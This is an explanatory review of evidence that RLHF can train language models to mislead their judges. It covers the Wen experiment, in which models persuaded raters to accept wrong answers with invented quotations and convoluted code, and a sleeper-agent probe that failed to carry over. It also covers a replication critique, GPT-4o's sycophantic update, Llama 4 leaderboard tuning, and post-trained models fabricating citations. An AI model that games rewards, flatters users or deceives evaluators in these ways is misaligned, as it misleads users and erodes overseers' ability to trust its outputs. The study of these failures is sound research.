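The researchers then trained the reading model with a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model with a reward only for passing every test. They had the same raters judge answers to 160 of the original 250 questions to test whether reinforcement learning itself or the imperfect rewards had made outputs misleading.

With the true reward, correctness improved on both tasks, which suggests that the training software worked. The false-positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit raters' weaknesses because the original rewards were imperfect.

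The programming result supports this fairly directly. The two training runs differed in how many tests a program had to pass. After training on all the tests, raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the programs' correctness better. The reading result is harder to interpret. The true reward did not depend on the argument, so the model was not trained to argue well. Raters often found its arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counted as a rejection. Weak arguments alone would therefore have kept the false-positive rate low.

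Raters' approval of these more accurate models rose only slightly or fell. A developer who looked only at approval would have preferred the models trained on imperfect rewards, which gained more approval but little or no accuracy.

### A detector that did not carry over

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading outputs by examining the model's internal activity instead of its text. They adapted a method that other researchers had used on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A small classifier, called a probe, uses the numbers inside the model as the model processes an output to estimate whether that output is bad.

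The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is chance. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than chance, even though the researchers tried many settings and reported the best result.

They take this as a warning against testing detectors only on models trained to misbehave. The failure doesn't show what happened inside the RLHF model. Its activity may contain signs of a wrong answer that this probe missed, or it may contain none because training merely taught the model a style that raters approve of.

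### The sample of questions

Wen and colleagues chose the 250 questions in each comparison based on whether the two models answered correctly, rather than taking a simple random sample. They first drew 200 questions that both models got right or both got wrong, balanced between these cases. They then added 50 that only one model got right. They probably added these later, since they mention in a footnote that they had focused on a different set of questions earlier in the study.

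To estimate approval, correctness and error rates for the whole test, Wen and colleagues weighted each group of questions by how common it was. If the models differed in correctness on 40% of all questions, the 50 questions of that type would make up a fifth of the sample but carry 40% of the weight in each estimate. A few unusual verdicts on those questions could noticeably change the approval and error rates.

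The false-positive rates don't depend on this weighting, but they come from only the roughly 100 questions per setup that both models got wrong. If one rater judged each output and the verdicts were independent, the margin of error for the increases would be about ±13 percentage points. The increase could then be from about 11 to 37 points for the task-specific reward and from about 5 to 32 for programming. An increase is likely in both cases, but its size is too uncertain for the first decimal place in the published figures to mean much.

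Ten programmers are also too few to represent programmers in general. Each judged many outputs, so one person's habits could affect dozens of verdicts. If a habit such as scanning for likely crashes was common among these students but rare among professional developers, the effect could be much smaller with professionals.

### Other limits of the test

Wen and colleagues point out that they did not vary the raters' ability or compare different time limits. The raters on the reading task had far too little time to read the passage. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the increase in false positives would remain if raters had fifteen minutes or already knew the story. OpenAI's two summarization studies suggest that such working conditions matter.

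The raters also judged only whether each output was correct, so a rater on the reading task couldn't record that an answer seemed right but its quotation looked invented. The researchers suggest that more detailed feedback might be more reliable. An error checklist helped raters in Hosking and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to expect this.

The two tasks also differ from most requests to a chatbot. Each has a definite standard of correctness, and in the reading task the model must argue for the side it chose, even if that side is wrong. Wen and colleagues expect similar results on open-ended questions and larger programming projects, because the people who judge those have similar weaknesses, but they did not test either.

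## The attempt to reproduce the Wen experiment, and its authors' reply

Lukas Fluri was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, when he began working with the code that Wen and colleagues had released in 2024. Micah Carroll advised him, and Aaryan Chandna later led further experiments. They had planned to repeat the study with feedback from AI systems instead of people. While rerunning the training, they found that the reading model had received only a short fragment of each story and that its reward model had received none of the story.

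Chandna and colleagues published their criticism online on December 1, 2025, about a year after first contacting the original team. They presented it at ICLR 2026, the machine-learning conference that had accepted Wen's paper the year before. They agree that training a model to win people's approval gives it an incentive to mislead them. But they object that the experiment's training setup was unrealistic, so it provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

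### Missing text in the reading task

In the first rerun, which used the general reward model and roughly the original settings, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the published results. But the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The SFT checkpoint that Wen's team had supplied already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the team had not known. A model that always picks the same letter scores 50% if A and B are right equally often, and the original RLHF model scored about 50%.

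The models the human raters judged may have been less one-sided. Wen's paper prints several of the RLHF model's reading answers, and they include both letters.

Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to a setting in the code that cut each passage off after 482 tokens. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, so the model usually received less than a tenth of the text. Llama 2 can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, so some shortening was unavoidable, but the code used only about an eighth of that limit.

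To measure how much this mattered, they gave GPT-4o the full story, the shortened story, the question and both answers. They asked it which answer was right, and then whether the shortened story contained enough information to reach that answer unambiguously. GPT-4o judged the shortened story insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions. With the full story, it chose the right answer for 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions, so it was fairly reliable at the task, though no person checked its judgments about whether the shortened stories were sufficient.

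These figures imply a rough limit on what the model could achieve. If it answered every sufficiently informed validation question correctly and guessed on the rest, its expected accuracy would be

$$0.136 + \frac{0.864}{2} \approx 57\%$$

GPT-4o applied a strict standard, so the model could do somewhat better by using partial clues. Still, with so little room to improve, it is much less surprising that RLHF "barely" improved correctness on the reading task.

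In both versions of the reading experiment, the reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it against the text. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story when it learned from ratings, whereas the general one learned from ordinary chat votes and lacked the story only when it scored the reading model's answers.

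| | Story text available in the original reading task |
|---|---|
| Model in training | First 482 tokens |
| Reward model | None |
| Human raters in the final test | Whole passage, for three minutes |

The paper's first author told the critics that the human judges in the earlier debate experiment, which supplied the ratings, could not read the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help. In some versions they heard arguments for both answers, and a tool showed them which quotations came from the story. Wen's reward models had no such tool, so training did not penalize the reading model for inventing quotations. This may be why it learned to invent better ones, such as the doctor's compliment in the story about Parks.

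The critics also write that the paper mentions neither the truncation nor the missing story. They are right about the truncation, but an appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them. A reader could easily have missed what this meant, because the same list also omits the story from the inputs of the reading model, which did receive the beginning of it.

### Shortened problems in the programming task

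The code for the programming task cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues say in their summary that this affected about 35% of prompts, but give roughly 30% in their detailed account. They don't explain the difference. The higher figure may include the tests that come with a problem, while the lower one refers only to descriptions.

The code also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, and some APPS reference solutions are longer than that. The critics suggest that the limit could have pushed the model toward dense code, which is harder for a rater to follow. They also suggest that a model shown only part of a problem might add branches for cases the missing part could mention. Both ideas fit the convoluted style of the wrong RLHF programs, but nobody has tested either.

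The criticism of the programming experiment is much weaker. In the December 2025 version, the critics write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect on programming. Unlike the reading reward model, the programming reward had access to the information needed to check an output, and Wen and colleagues had disclosed how few tests it used.

### A repaired training run

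Chandna's team repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They made several changes at once:

- Both the model in training and the reward model received the full story.
- Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000 tokens, replaced Llama 2 7B.
- The model gave its reasoning first and its answer afterward. In the original setup it had named an answer first and then argued for it.
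- A new prompt told the reward model to judge whether the chosen answer was correct. It also explained that a separate check would label each quotation as verified or unverified.

Reward and accuracy now rose together. The critics report in their appendix that accuracy rose from 36% to 70% over 30,000 training episodes. Elsewhere they report a rise from 49% to 72% and compare it with a fall from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment.

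They don't reconcile the two starting values, but unfinished answers may explain the gap. Early in training, accuracy dipped when the model sometimes reached its length limit before naming an answer. A model that guesses between two answers but fails to finish 28% of its responses would score 36%. If unfinished answers lowered the starting score, part of the 34-point gain came from learning to finish in the required format. The final accuracy is therefore better evidence than the size of the gain. At 70% or 72%, it is well above chance and the rough limit of 57% that the shortened stories imposed, and the model no longer favored one letter.

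This result undermines the idea that training against a general reward model must leave accuracy unchanged on this task. It does not show that the repaired model had stopped misleading people, because no one showed its outputs to human raters. A model can answer more questions correctly while its remaining errors become more convincing. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, and raters approve 40% of wrong answers before training and 60% after. Out of 100 answers, raters would approve about 17 wrong ones, down from 20. A user would be better off overall, but each wrong answer would be harder to catch, and Wen's false-positive rate measures that difficulty.

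### Restoring the missing text

The critics then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a setup to see what it contributed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but again shortened the stories for the model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. The critics define reward hacking here as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that did not happen.

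| | Shortened story for the model, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original prompts | Reward rises, accuracy falls slightly | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, new prompts | Accuracy near chance, no reward hacking by the critics' definition | Accuracy rises to 70–72% |

The right-hand side of the second row shows that the full story made a large difference to accuracy. But the left-hand column conflicts with the stronger claim in the critics' summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. The hacking did not return when the text was missing again, so missing text alone was not enough to produce it. Something about the older model or the original prompts must also have contributed.

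The fall in accuracy might still have depended on the missing text. Testing that would require giving Llama 2 the full story and seeing whether accuracy still fell, but the average passage is too long for its context window. The test would be possible with a similar model that has a longer context window, or with shorter stories.

Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately, so they can't say which removed the effect. They argue that the original result is fragile either way. If the new model removed the effect, it may not carry over to other models. If the new prompts did, a modest step toward a realistic setup was enough. They say they stopped there partly because each full-story run took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

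The critics' definition of reward hacking also excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near 50%. Such a model would fit the main results of Wen and colleagues, who claimed only that raters' approval rose and correctness hardly changed, not that accuracy fell. The ablation could have produced a model that misleads people as much as the original did, but only a test with human raters could have shown whether it did.

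### Parts of the experiment that the critics did not rerun

The critics argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, and Wen's own explanation includes this step too. If the exploitation disappears in a realistic setup, they expect the misleading behavior to disappear as well. This is reasonable, but they define exploitation by a drop in accuracy, and a model can learn to write more persuasively without becoming less accurate.

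They also did not repair the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. They expect the task-specific version to have the same faults, since its reward model never saw the stories, even during training on people's ratings. The faults therefore probably mattered there too, though it is unclear how much.

As a result, one of the two increases in Wen's abstract comes from the experiment with the task-specific reward and the other from the programming experiment, not from the setup that the critics repaired.

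### The original authors' reply

The December 2025 version of the criticism includes a reply from Wen's team that the ICLR version leaves out. They write that they deliberately used flawed reward models to imitate flawed supervision in a "model organism", a system built to study a problem under controlled conditions. They say they did not intend the models to deceive people, did not prompt or fine-tune them to do so, and did not reward deception directly. They argue that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting behavior intentional, because ordinary reward models and automatic metrics can also be exploited.

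On truncation, they answer that popular reinforcement-learning tools, including trlx, which they used, commonly shorten long inputs. They accept that the leading laboratories may have enough computing power to train on long texts but think many other companies do not. On the missing story, they say they were simulating people with too little time to check a long article, as earlier debate studies had done. They still describe the effect as unintended but recognize that intention is a matter of degree and that people can disagree about where to draw the line.

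The reply is strongest on the difference between the reward model and the raters. The raters could read the passage, and the language model had never trained on their verdicts. Its wrong answers still convinced them more often, so what it had learned worked on judges who had more information than the reward model.

The comparison with hurried people is less convincing. A rater with three minutes can search the passage for a quotation and reject an answer if it isn't there. Wen's reward models could not do this, so they rewarded invented evidence more freely than even a careless human judge with the text would. Truncation may also be common in the software, but that does not mean developers commonly train models on question sets in which nearly nine in ten questions lack the information needed to answer them.

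The description of the study as a model organism also fits poorly with the paper. Wen and colleagues called their setup a "standard RLHF pipeline" and contrasted it with an earlier study that "uses brittle rewards designed to be hacked." A reader would not have expected the flaws to be deliberate. The reply does not discuss the repaired run or the ablation.

### Related experiments from 2026

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a rerun of Wen's human study. Two experiments from summer 2026 are relevant to parts of the dispute, but both measured correctness automatically and used no human raters.

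*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can learn to exploit a judge that has all the relevant text. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and the written solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The model being trained received the judge's average verdict as its reward.

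Accuracy on new problems rose to a peak of about 73% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to whether the answers were right. Missing context can't explain this, since the judge saw the whole problem. The judge's limited ability is a more likely cause. When asked to solve the problems itself, it got about two-thirds right, and the model in training soon surpassed it.

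The team also trained a version in which the model acted as a critic of its own solutions before the judge decided. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer, and peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. The researchers had to limit the length of the criticisms because the critic otherwise learned to win almost every time by writing more. The judge was an AI model applying written instructions, so these results don't show that people would have accepted the wrong solutions.

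The other experiment is closer to Wen's programming setup and gives a more reassuring result. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 short Python exercises. Zhang rewarded one version for passing the exercises' original tests, about three per problem, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 automatically generated tests. Training was otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps for each version.

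Weak tests do not inevitably teach a model to write wrong programs that pass. During training, the share of such programs stayed flat in two families of models and fell in a third. Training did reward many wrong programs. In the main model family, Zhang judged that 48% of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set contained genuine errors. But untrained models already made the same kinds of error, and training did not make them more common. On new exercises, the version trained on the larger set finished only 0.2 percentage points ahead of the version trained on the original tests, a difference compatible with no effect.

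Wen's models had 7 billion parameters and worked on harder problems, while Zhang's had 1 to 1.5 billion. Longer training or more capable models could give a different result. Zhang's experiment also didn't measure whether the programs became harder to read, which was one reason Wen's raters missed errors. It does show that a reward based on a few easy tests can leave correctness almost unharmed, so weak tests alone don't explain why Wen's programming model didn't improve.

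### Misled raters and the role of ordinary RLHF

Wen's experiment supports one claim about what happened to its raters and another about what RLHF does, and the criticism affects them very differently. The first claim is that these particular models misled the people who judged them. The raters approved more of the wrong outputs after RLHF, whatever the faults in training. The small samples made the size of the increase uncertain even before anyone examined the code.

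The second claim, that ordinary RLHF causes this, depends on whether the training resembled what developers normally do. The training for the reading task mostly did not. A developer who wanted correct answers would try to give the model enough of the story to find them, and the repaired run shows that accuracy can improve greatly with the full text, a better model and better prompts. This criticism applies less to the programming result, but that setup only simulated RLHF.

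A direct test would have people judge the repaired model's answers before and after training, and compare only the questions that both versions got wrong. It would need more questions than Wen's team used. With error rates of 51% and 28%, both versions would be wrong on about 14% of questions if their errors were unrelated, and on at most 28%. To get 100 such questions, roughly as many as in each of Wen's comparisons, the test would have to start with about 360 to 700.

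## Two product releases of 2025: GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, members of the public tried new versions of two commercial models and liked both at first. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT but withdrew the update within days because the model flattered its users. Visitors to the Chatbot Arena website voted in favor of a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that was different from the one Meta released.

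Both cases concern what happens when a developer keeps tuning a model for approval after preference training, so neither compares a model before and after RLHF.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

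OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

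OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. With only two signals, the total reward would be

$$r = w\,r_{\text{primary}} + (1-w)\,r_{\text{users}}$$

Suppose the primary signal scores a balanced reply one point higher than a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. The balanced reply then gets the higher total only if $w$ is above two-thirds. Lowering $w$ from 0.8 to 0.6 would therefore put the flattering reply ahead, even with each signal's scores unchanged. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published no weights.

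OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no training runs that added the changes one at a time, so the thumbs data may have mattered less than OpenAI suggested in its second post. In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback in general, and said it already used thumbs data in training.

### Why the tests did not stop the release

Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test of the candidate model against the current one with a small number of users, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and usage patterns. Users who tried the GPT-4o update seemed to like it, but OpenAI did not report a win rate or sample size.

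Good thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were partly to be expected, because such ratings had also supplied a training reward. OpenAI's 2019 summarization study had a similar weakness, since its evaluators came from the pool of labelers who had trained the model. A short test also can't measure what people think of a flattering assistant after a month of taking its advice.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable response from users than to the testers' unease, which it later described as the wrong call.

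OpenAI has since said it will treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, offer users an opt-in trial phase, and give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first post, OpenAI said it planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when collecting feedback.

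Giving expert testers more weight seems sensible, but we can't judge their reliability from one failure. OpenAI does not report how often they felt uneasy about an update that then caused no trouble.

The "before" model in this A/B test was the previous GPT-4o, which had already been through SFT and reinforcement learning. The new version differed from it in data and use of memory as well as rewards. To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train two versions that differed only in that signal and let users compare them.

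### Do people prefer agreement?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They examined 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers made for Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 labeled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices.

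Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which reply crowdworkers chose, but no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Crowdworkers also favored several better qualities, including truthfulness.

In a second experiment, crowdworkers chose between a reply that explained why a user's belief was mistaken and one that convincingly endorsed the mistake. The researchers used 266 misconceptions and picked each endorsement from 4,096 attempts, so these were unusually persuasive errors. People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had no internet access. (The study's figures of 95% and 45% for sycophantic wins describe an Anthropic reward model. The first is against bare corrections, and the second is against explained corrections on the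 hardest misconceptions.)

Two papers from 2026 suggest that human preferences are a less important cause of sycophancy than they had seemed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines the same Anthropic data, Chatbot Arena votes and a third dataset. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested open models after each stage of training and found that sycophancy was largely present by the end of SFT, with preference training often adding little or nothing.

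Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, though some forms increased during it. These findings don't rule out OpenAI's account of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. Users gave a thumbs up or down to replies in their own conversations, and those ratings may favor agreement more than labelers' comparisons do.

### Users and hired labelers

The people who judged these two products worked under different conditions from the labelers in earlier studies:

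| | ChatGPT users | Chatbot Arena visitors | Hired labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose request | Their own | Their own | Usually someone else's |
| Usual judgment | Thumbs up or down on one reply | Better of two replies, or a tie | Better of two or more replies |
| Guidelines | None | None beyond choosing the better reply | Usually written, sometimes with training |
| Who responds | Anyone who bothers to click | Anyone who visits and votes | Everyone assigned the task |

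Users know what they meant by a request, while OpenAI's InstructGPT labelers had to infer it. But users may also enjoy being told that their bad plan is brilliant, and a labeler has no stake in the plan. The crowdworkers in Sharma's second experiment didn't necessarily hold the misconceptions in the exchanges they judged, and people who did might have chosen the flattering reply more often.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also come only from users who choose to give them. If pleased users click more readily than mildly disappointed ones, a model can get more approval without satisfying more people. Paying labelers to judge every item avoids this problem, but they may rush, as the labelers in the 2019 study did.

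### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Maverick on April 5, 2025, in *The Llama 4 herd* and reported a score of 1417 on LMArena's Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. LMArena uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into Elo-style scores.

The score came from what Meta called an "experimental chat version". The Interconnects newsletter article *Llama 4* quotes this phrase and criticizes Meta for not releasing the model behind its main result. Many people had already noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on Chatbot Arena than elsewhere.

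LMArena then added the released version to the site. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version had ranked second and the released one came 32nd. The thirty-place drop may overstate the difference between them, because many models have nearly equal scores. In an audit of the leaderboard published the same month, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies finished 17 points apart, with four other models between them, although a 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 52%.

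LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement (reproduced in Willison, 2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference," and promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the old rules did not specifically forbid customized models. The model's name on the site also included the word "Experimental".

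The experimental version fell from second place to fifth under LMArena's style control, which corrects for length and formatting. Length and formatting therefore explain some of its success, but probably not most of it. The correction doesn't cover emoticons or a chatty tone, so the corrected score still includes any votes gained through them.

The two Mavericks provide a better-defined comparison for studying RLHF than the GPT-4o test, because LMArena described the experimental version as optimized for human preference. But the released version had also been through preference training, so it isn't a model from before RLHF. Meta told The Verge only that it tries many versions and that the experimental version was optimized for chat. It did not specify what data, rewards or instructions differed. The published ranks also come from votes against many other models, not from a direct comparison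 of the two. Visitors could not see the models' names, but anyone who had read about the emoticons might have recognized the experimental version.

### The dispute over private testing

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed variants on Chatbot Arena in the month before the release. It also found 16 more on the site's separate vision leaderboard. Developers didn't have to publish a score for every variant, so they could try many and announce only the best.

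Choosing the highest of several scores raises the expected result, even without further training. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 variants averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 27 about 2.0, and the best of 50 about 2.2. If 27 variants are equally good but chance spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 15 points, the winner will seem about 30 points better than the rest, and that lead will disappear as new votes come in. If the 15 points reflect real differences in how much visitors like the variants, the lead will last.

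Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported it as about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. The two figures can't come from the same settings, since more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily.

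LMArena estimates the lead at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as fresh votes accumulate. That is plausible for the part due to luck. With 3,000 votes per variant against equal opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, which implies a lead of about 14 for the best of 50. But the estimate leaves out lasting differences between variants, which LMArena regards as real improvements. It thinks helping developers find their best model is good.

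Maverick shows the problem with that defense. Visitors preferred the experimental version by a margin too large to be luck, but people who downloaded Maverick did not get that version. Selecting a model by visitors' votes also optimizes for human preference, so it can reward a pleasing style just as RLHF can.

The researchers tested the effect on the real site as well as in simulation. Two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B scored 1069 and 1052. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference between the identical copies' scores was within the expected statistical noise, and objected that the researchers had omitted the confidence intervals. The paper now includes them, and they overlap for both pairs. The overlap doesn't resolve the complaint about selection, because a developer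 allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

Singh and colleagues also argued that access to Chatbot Arena data helps developers tune their models to the preferences of its visitors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure how real visitors would vote. The objection is fair, because the paper's 112% "performance gain" is the relative increase in a win rate judged by GPT-4o.

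Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the site, and LMArena was defending its leaderboard. The researchers wanted LMArena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many variants each developer could test at a time, for example to three. LMArena replied that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several variants if there was capacity. It didn't adopt the limit, but said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes.

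## Whether the false-positive finding extends to production models

After RLHF, raters in the experiment by Wen and colleagues approved 18 to 24 percentage points more of the wrong answers. The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the reading model trained on stories with most of the text missing. For a deployed assistant to show the same effect on its users, four things would have to be true:

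- The reward often fails to detect wrong answers.
- The model can earn more by making wrong answers convincing than by getting more answers right.
- People miss the same errors that the reward misses.
- Users check answers as little as Wen's raters did.

These conditions seem most likely to occur together on difficult requests that no automatic test can check, such as legal or medical advice, and least likely on mathematics and code with thorough tests. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often they occur together in current products. For example, OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted each reward in the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

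### Rewards that fail to detect errors

Post-training now often includes rewards for verifiably correct answers, which give no credit for a wrong answer, however convincing. When Wen and colleagues used such a reward, the false-positive rate rose much less.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) notes that models rewarded only for the final answer regularly reach the correct one through incorrect steps. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, describes a recent audit of frontier models by Ren and colleagues, who looked for right answers reached through an invalid shortcut. The share of such shortcuts rose from 2.2% on the easiest science and mathematics problems to 37.4% on the hardest. In these cases, a rater would be right to approve the final answer, but a user who relies on the reasoning might be making a mistake.

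Automatic checks can also have gaps. Naboulsi cites another audit, in which Zhong and colleagues found exploitable checks in 16% of 1,968 benchmark tasks. Those tasks came from test sets, so the share in developers' training data could be higher or lower.

Many requests have no automatic check. Naboulsi studied one such case, requests for sources, with 900 questions about US case law, scientific literature and medicine. For a third of the questions, no correct citation existed, so any citation a model offered was false. The models were open-weight, had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and came from several stages of training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for post-trained models. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in the three original base models.

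Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. The model scored the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. A reward based on the number of sources, with no check that they exist, would therefore favor the models that fabricated most.

This doesn't show that such a reward caused the fabrication. Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, and the post-trained models may simply have been better at following an instruction to supply sources. Post-training also includes supervised fine-tuning, so the increase can't be attributed to RLHF alone. A language model with web search checked the citations, and no one tested whether people would have believed them.

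Longer context windows remove one weakness of Wen's reading task, because the model and the reward model can both receive the whole source, as they did in the later rerun. But a reward model with the full text can still miss errors, as a person can.

### When persuasion earns more than correctness

A reward based on approval rises when the model becomes more accurate, but also when its false-positive rate rises. Suppose the model gives right answers to a share $c$ of requests, and the reward approves a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. A small increase in accuracy then adds $a-b$ times that increase to the average reward, and a small increase in $b$ adds $1-c$ times that increase. With invented values of 90% for $a$ and 40% for $b$, the gains in approval are:

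| Accuracy at the start | Gain from 10 points more accuracy | Gain from a false-positive rate 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 8 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 90% | 5 points | 1 point |

More capable models therefore have less to gain from persuasion on tasks they can mostly solve. But developers have little reason to keep training on those tasks, and models have more to gain from persuasion on harder ones. The outcome also depends on whether accuracy or persuasion is easier to learn. Wen's reading model saw so little of each story that it could hardly learn to be more accurate.

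Adding a verified reward shifts the incentive toward accuracy. If half the reward depends on correctness and half on approval, then at 50% accuracy, raising accuracy by ten points adds 7.5 points of reward, while raising the false-positive rate by ten points adds 2.5. But if the verified half covers only mathematics and code, the incentives on other requests stay the same.

Verified rewards can still encourage bluffing. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a confident wrong answer scores the same as an honest admission of failure, so the model does better by guessing. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) sorted the wrong answers of small models into those that admitted failure, those that ended without an admission, and those presented as successes. It found that reinforcement learning made the admissions unstable.

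Post-training can also improve accuracy on some questions and reduce it on others. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), post-training reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warmer raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four tests. The largest increase, 8.6 points, was on medical questions. These results don't show whether people found the wrong answers more convincing.

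### People who miss what the reward misses

A model can exploit its reward without fooling people, as happened in OpenAI's 2020 summarization study. The false-positive rate rises only if people also miss the errors that the reward does not penalize.

Expert annotators should make this less likely. The review *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* reports that people overlook a model's errors more often when they don't know the subject. But experts also miss errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had code reviewed by contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, five times as long as Wen's programmers had. They still missed many bugs that other contractors had deliberately inserted, and were sometimes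 unfamiliar with the Python library involved.

When an AI judge supplies the reward, the model learns to make errors that the judge misses. If people tend to miss different errors, some of these would be obvious to them. Wen's programming result shows that this isn't guaranteed. The reward there came from two automatic tests, yet people who wrote their own tests also missed errors in the resulting programs.

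### How carefully users check

Wen's raters worked under strict time limits but earned more for a correct verdict. Users have no fixed limit but often have less reason to check. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use generative AI to draft clinical documents, respondents reported verifying an average of 70% of the content. Those who trusted the tools more checked less completely, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey doesn't show whether respondents were careless or sensibly concentrated on risky passages, or whether unchecked errors reached patients' records.

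According to the review *Why we believe chatbots*, users' trust is more closely tied to a reply's polish than to its accuracy. If preference training makes replies more polished, users might therefore check them less, even if the errors are no harder to find.

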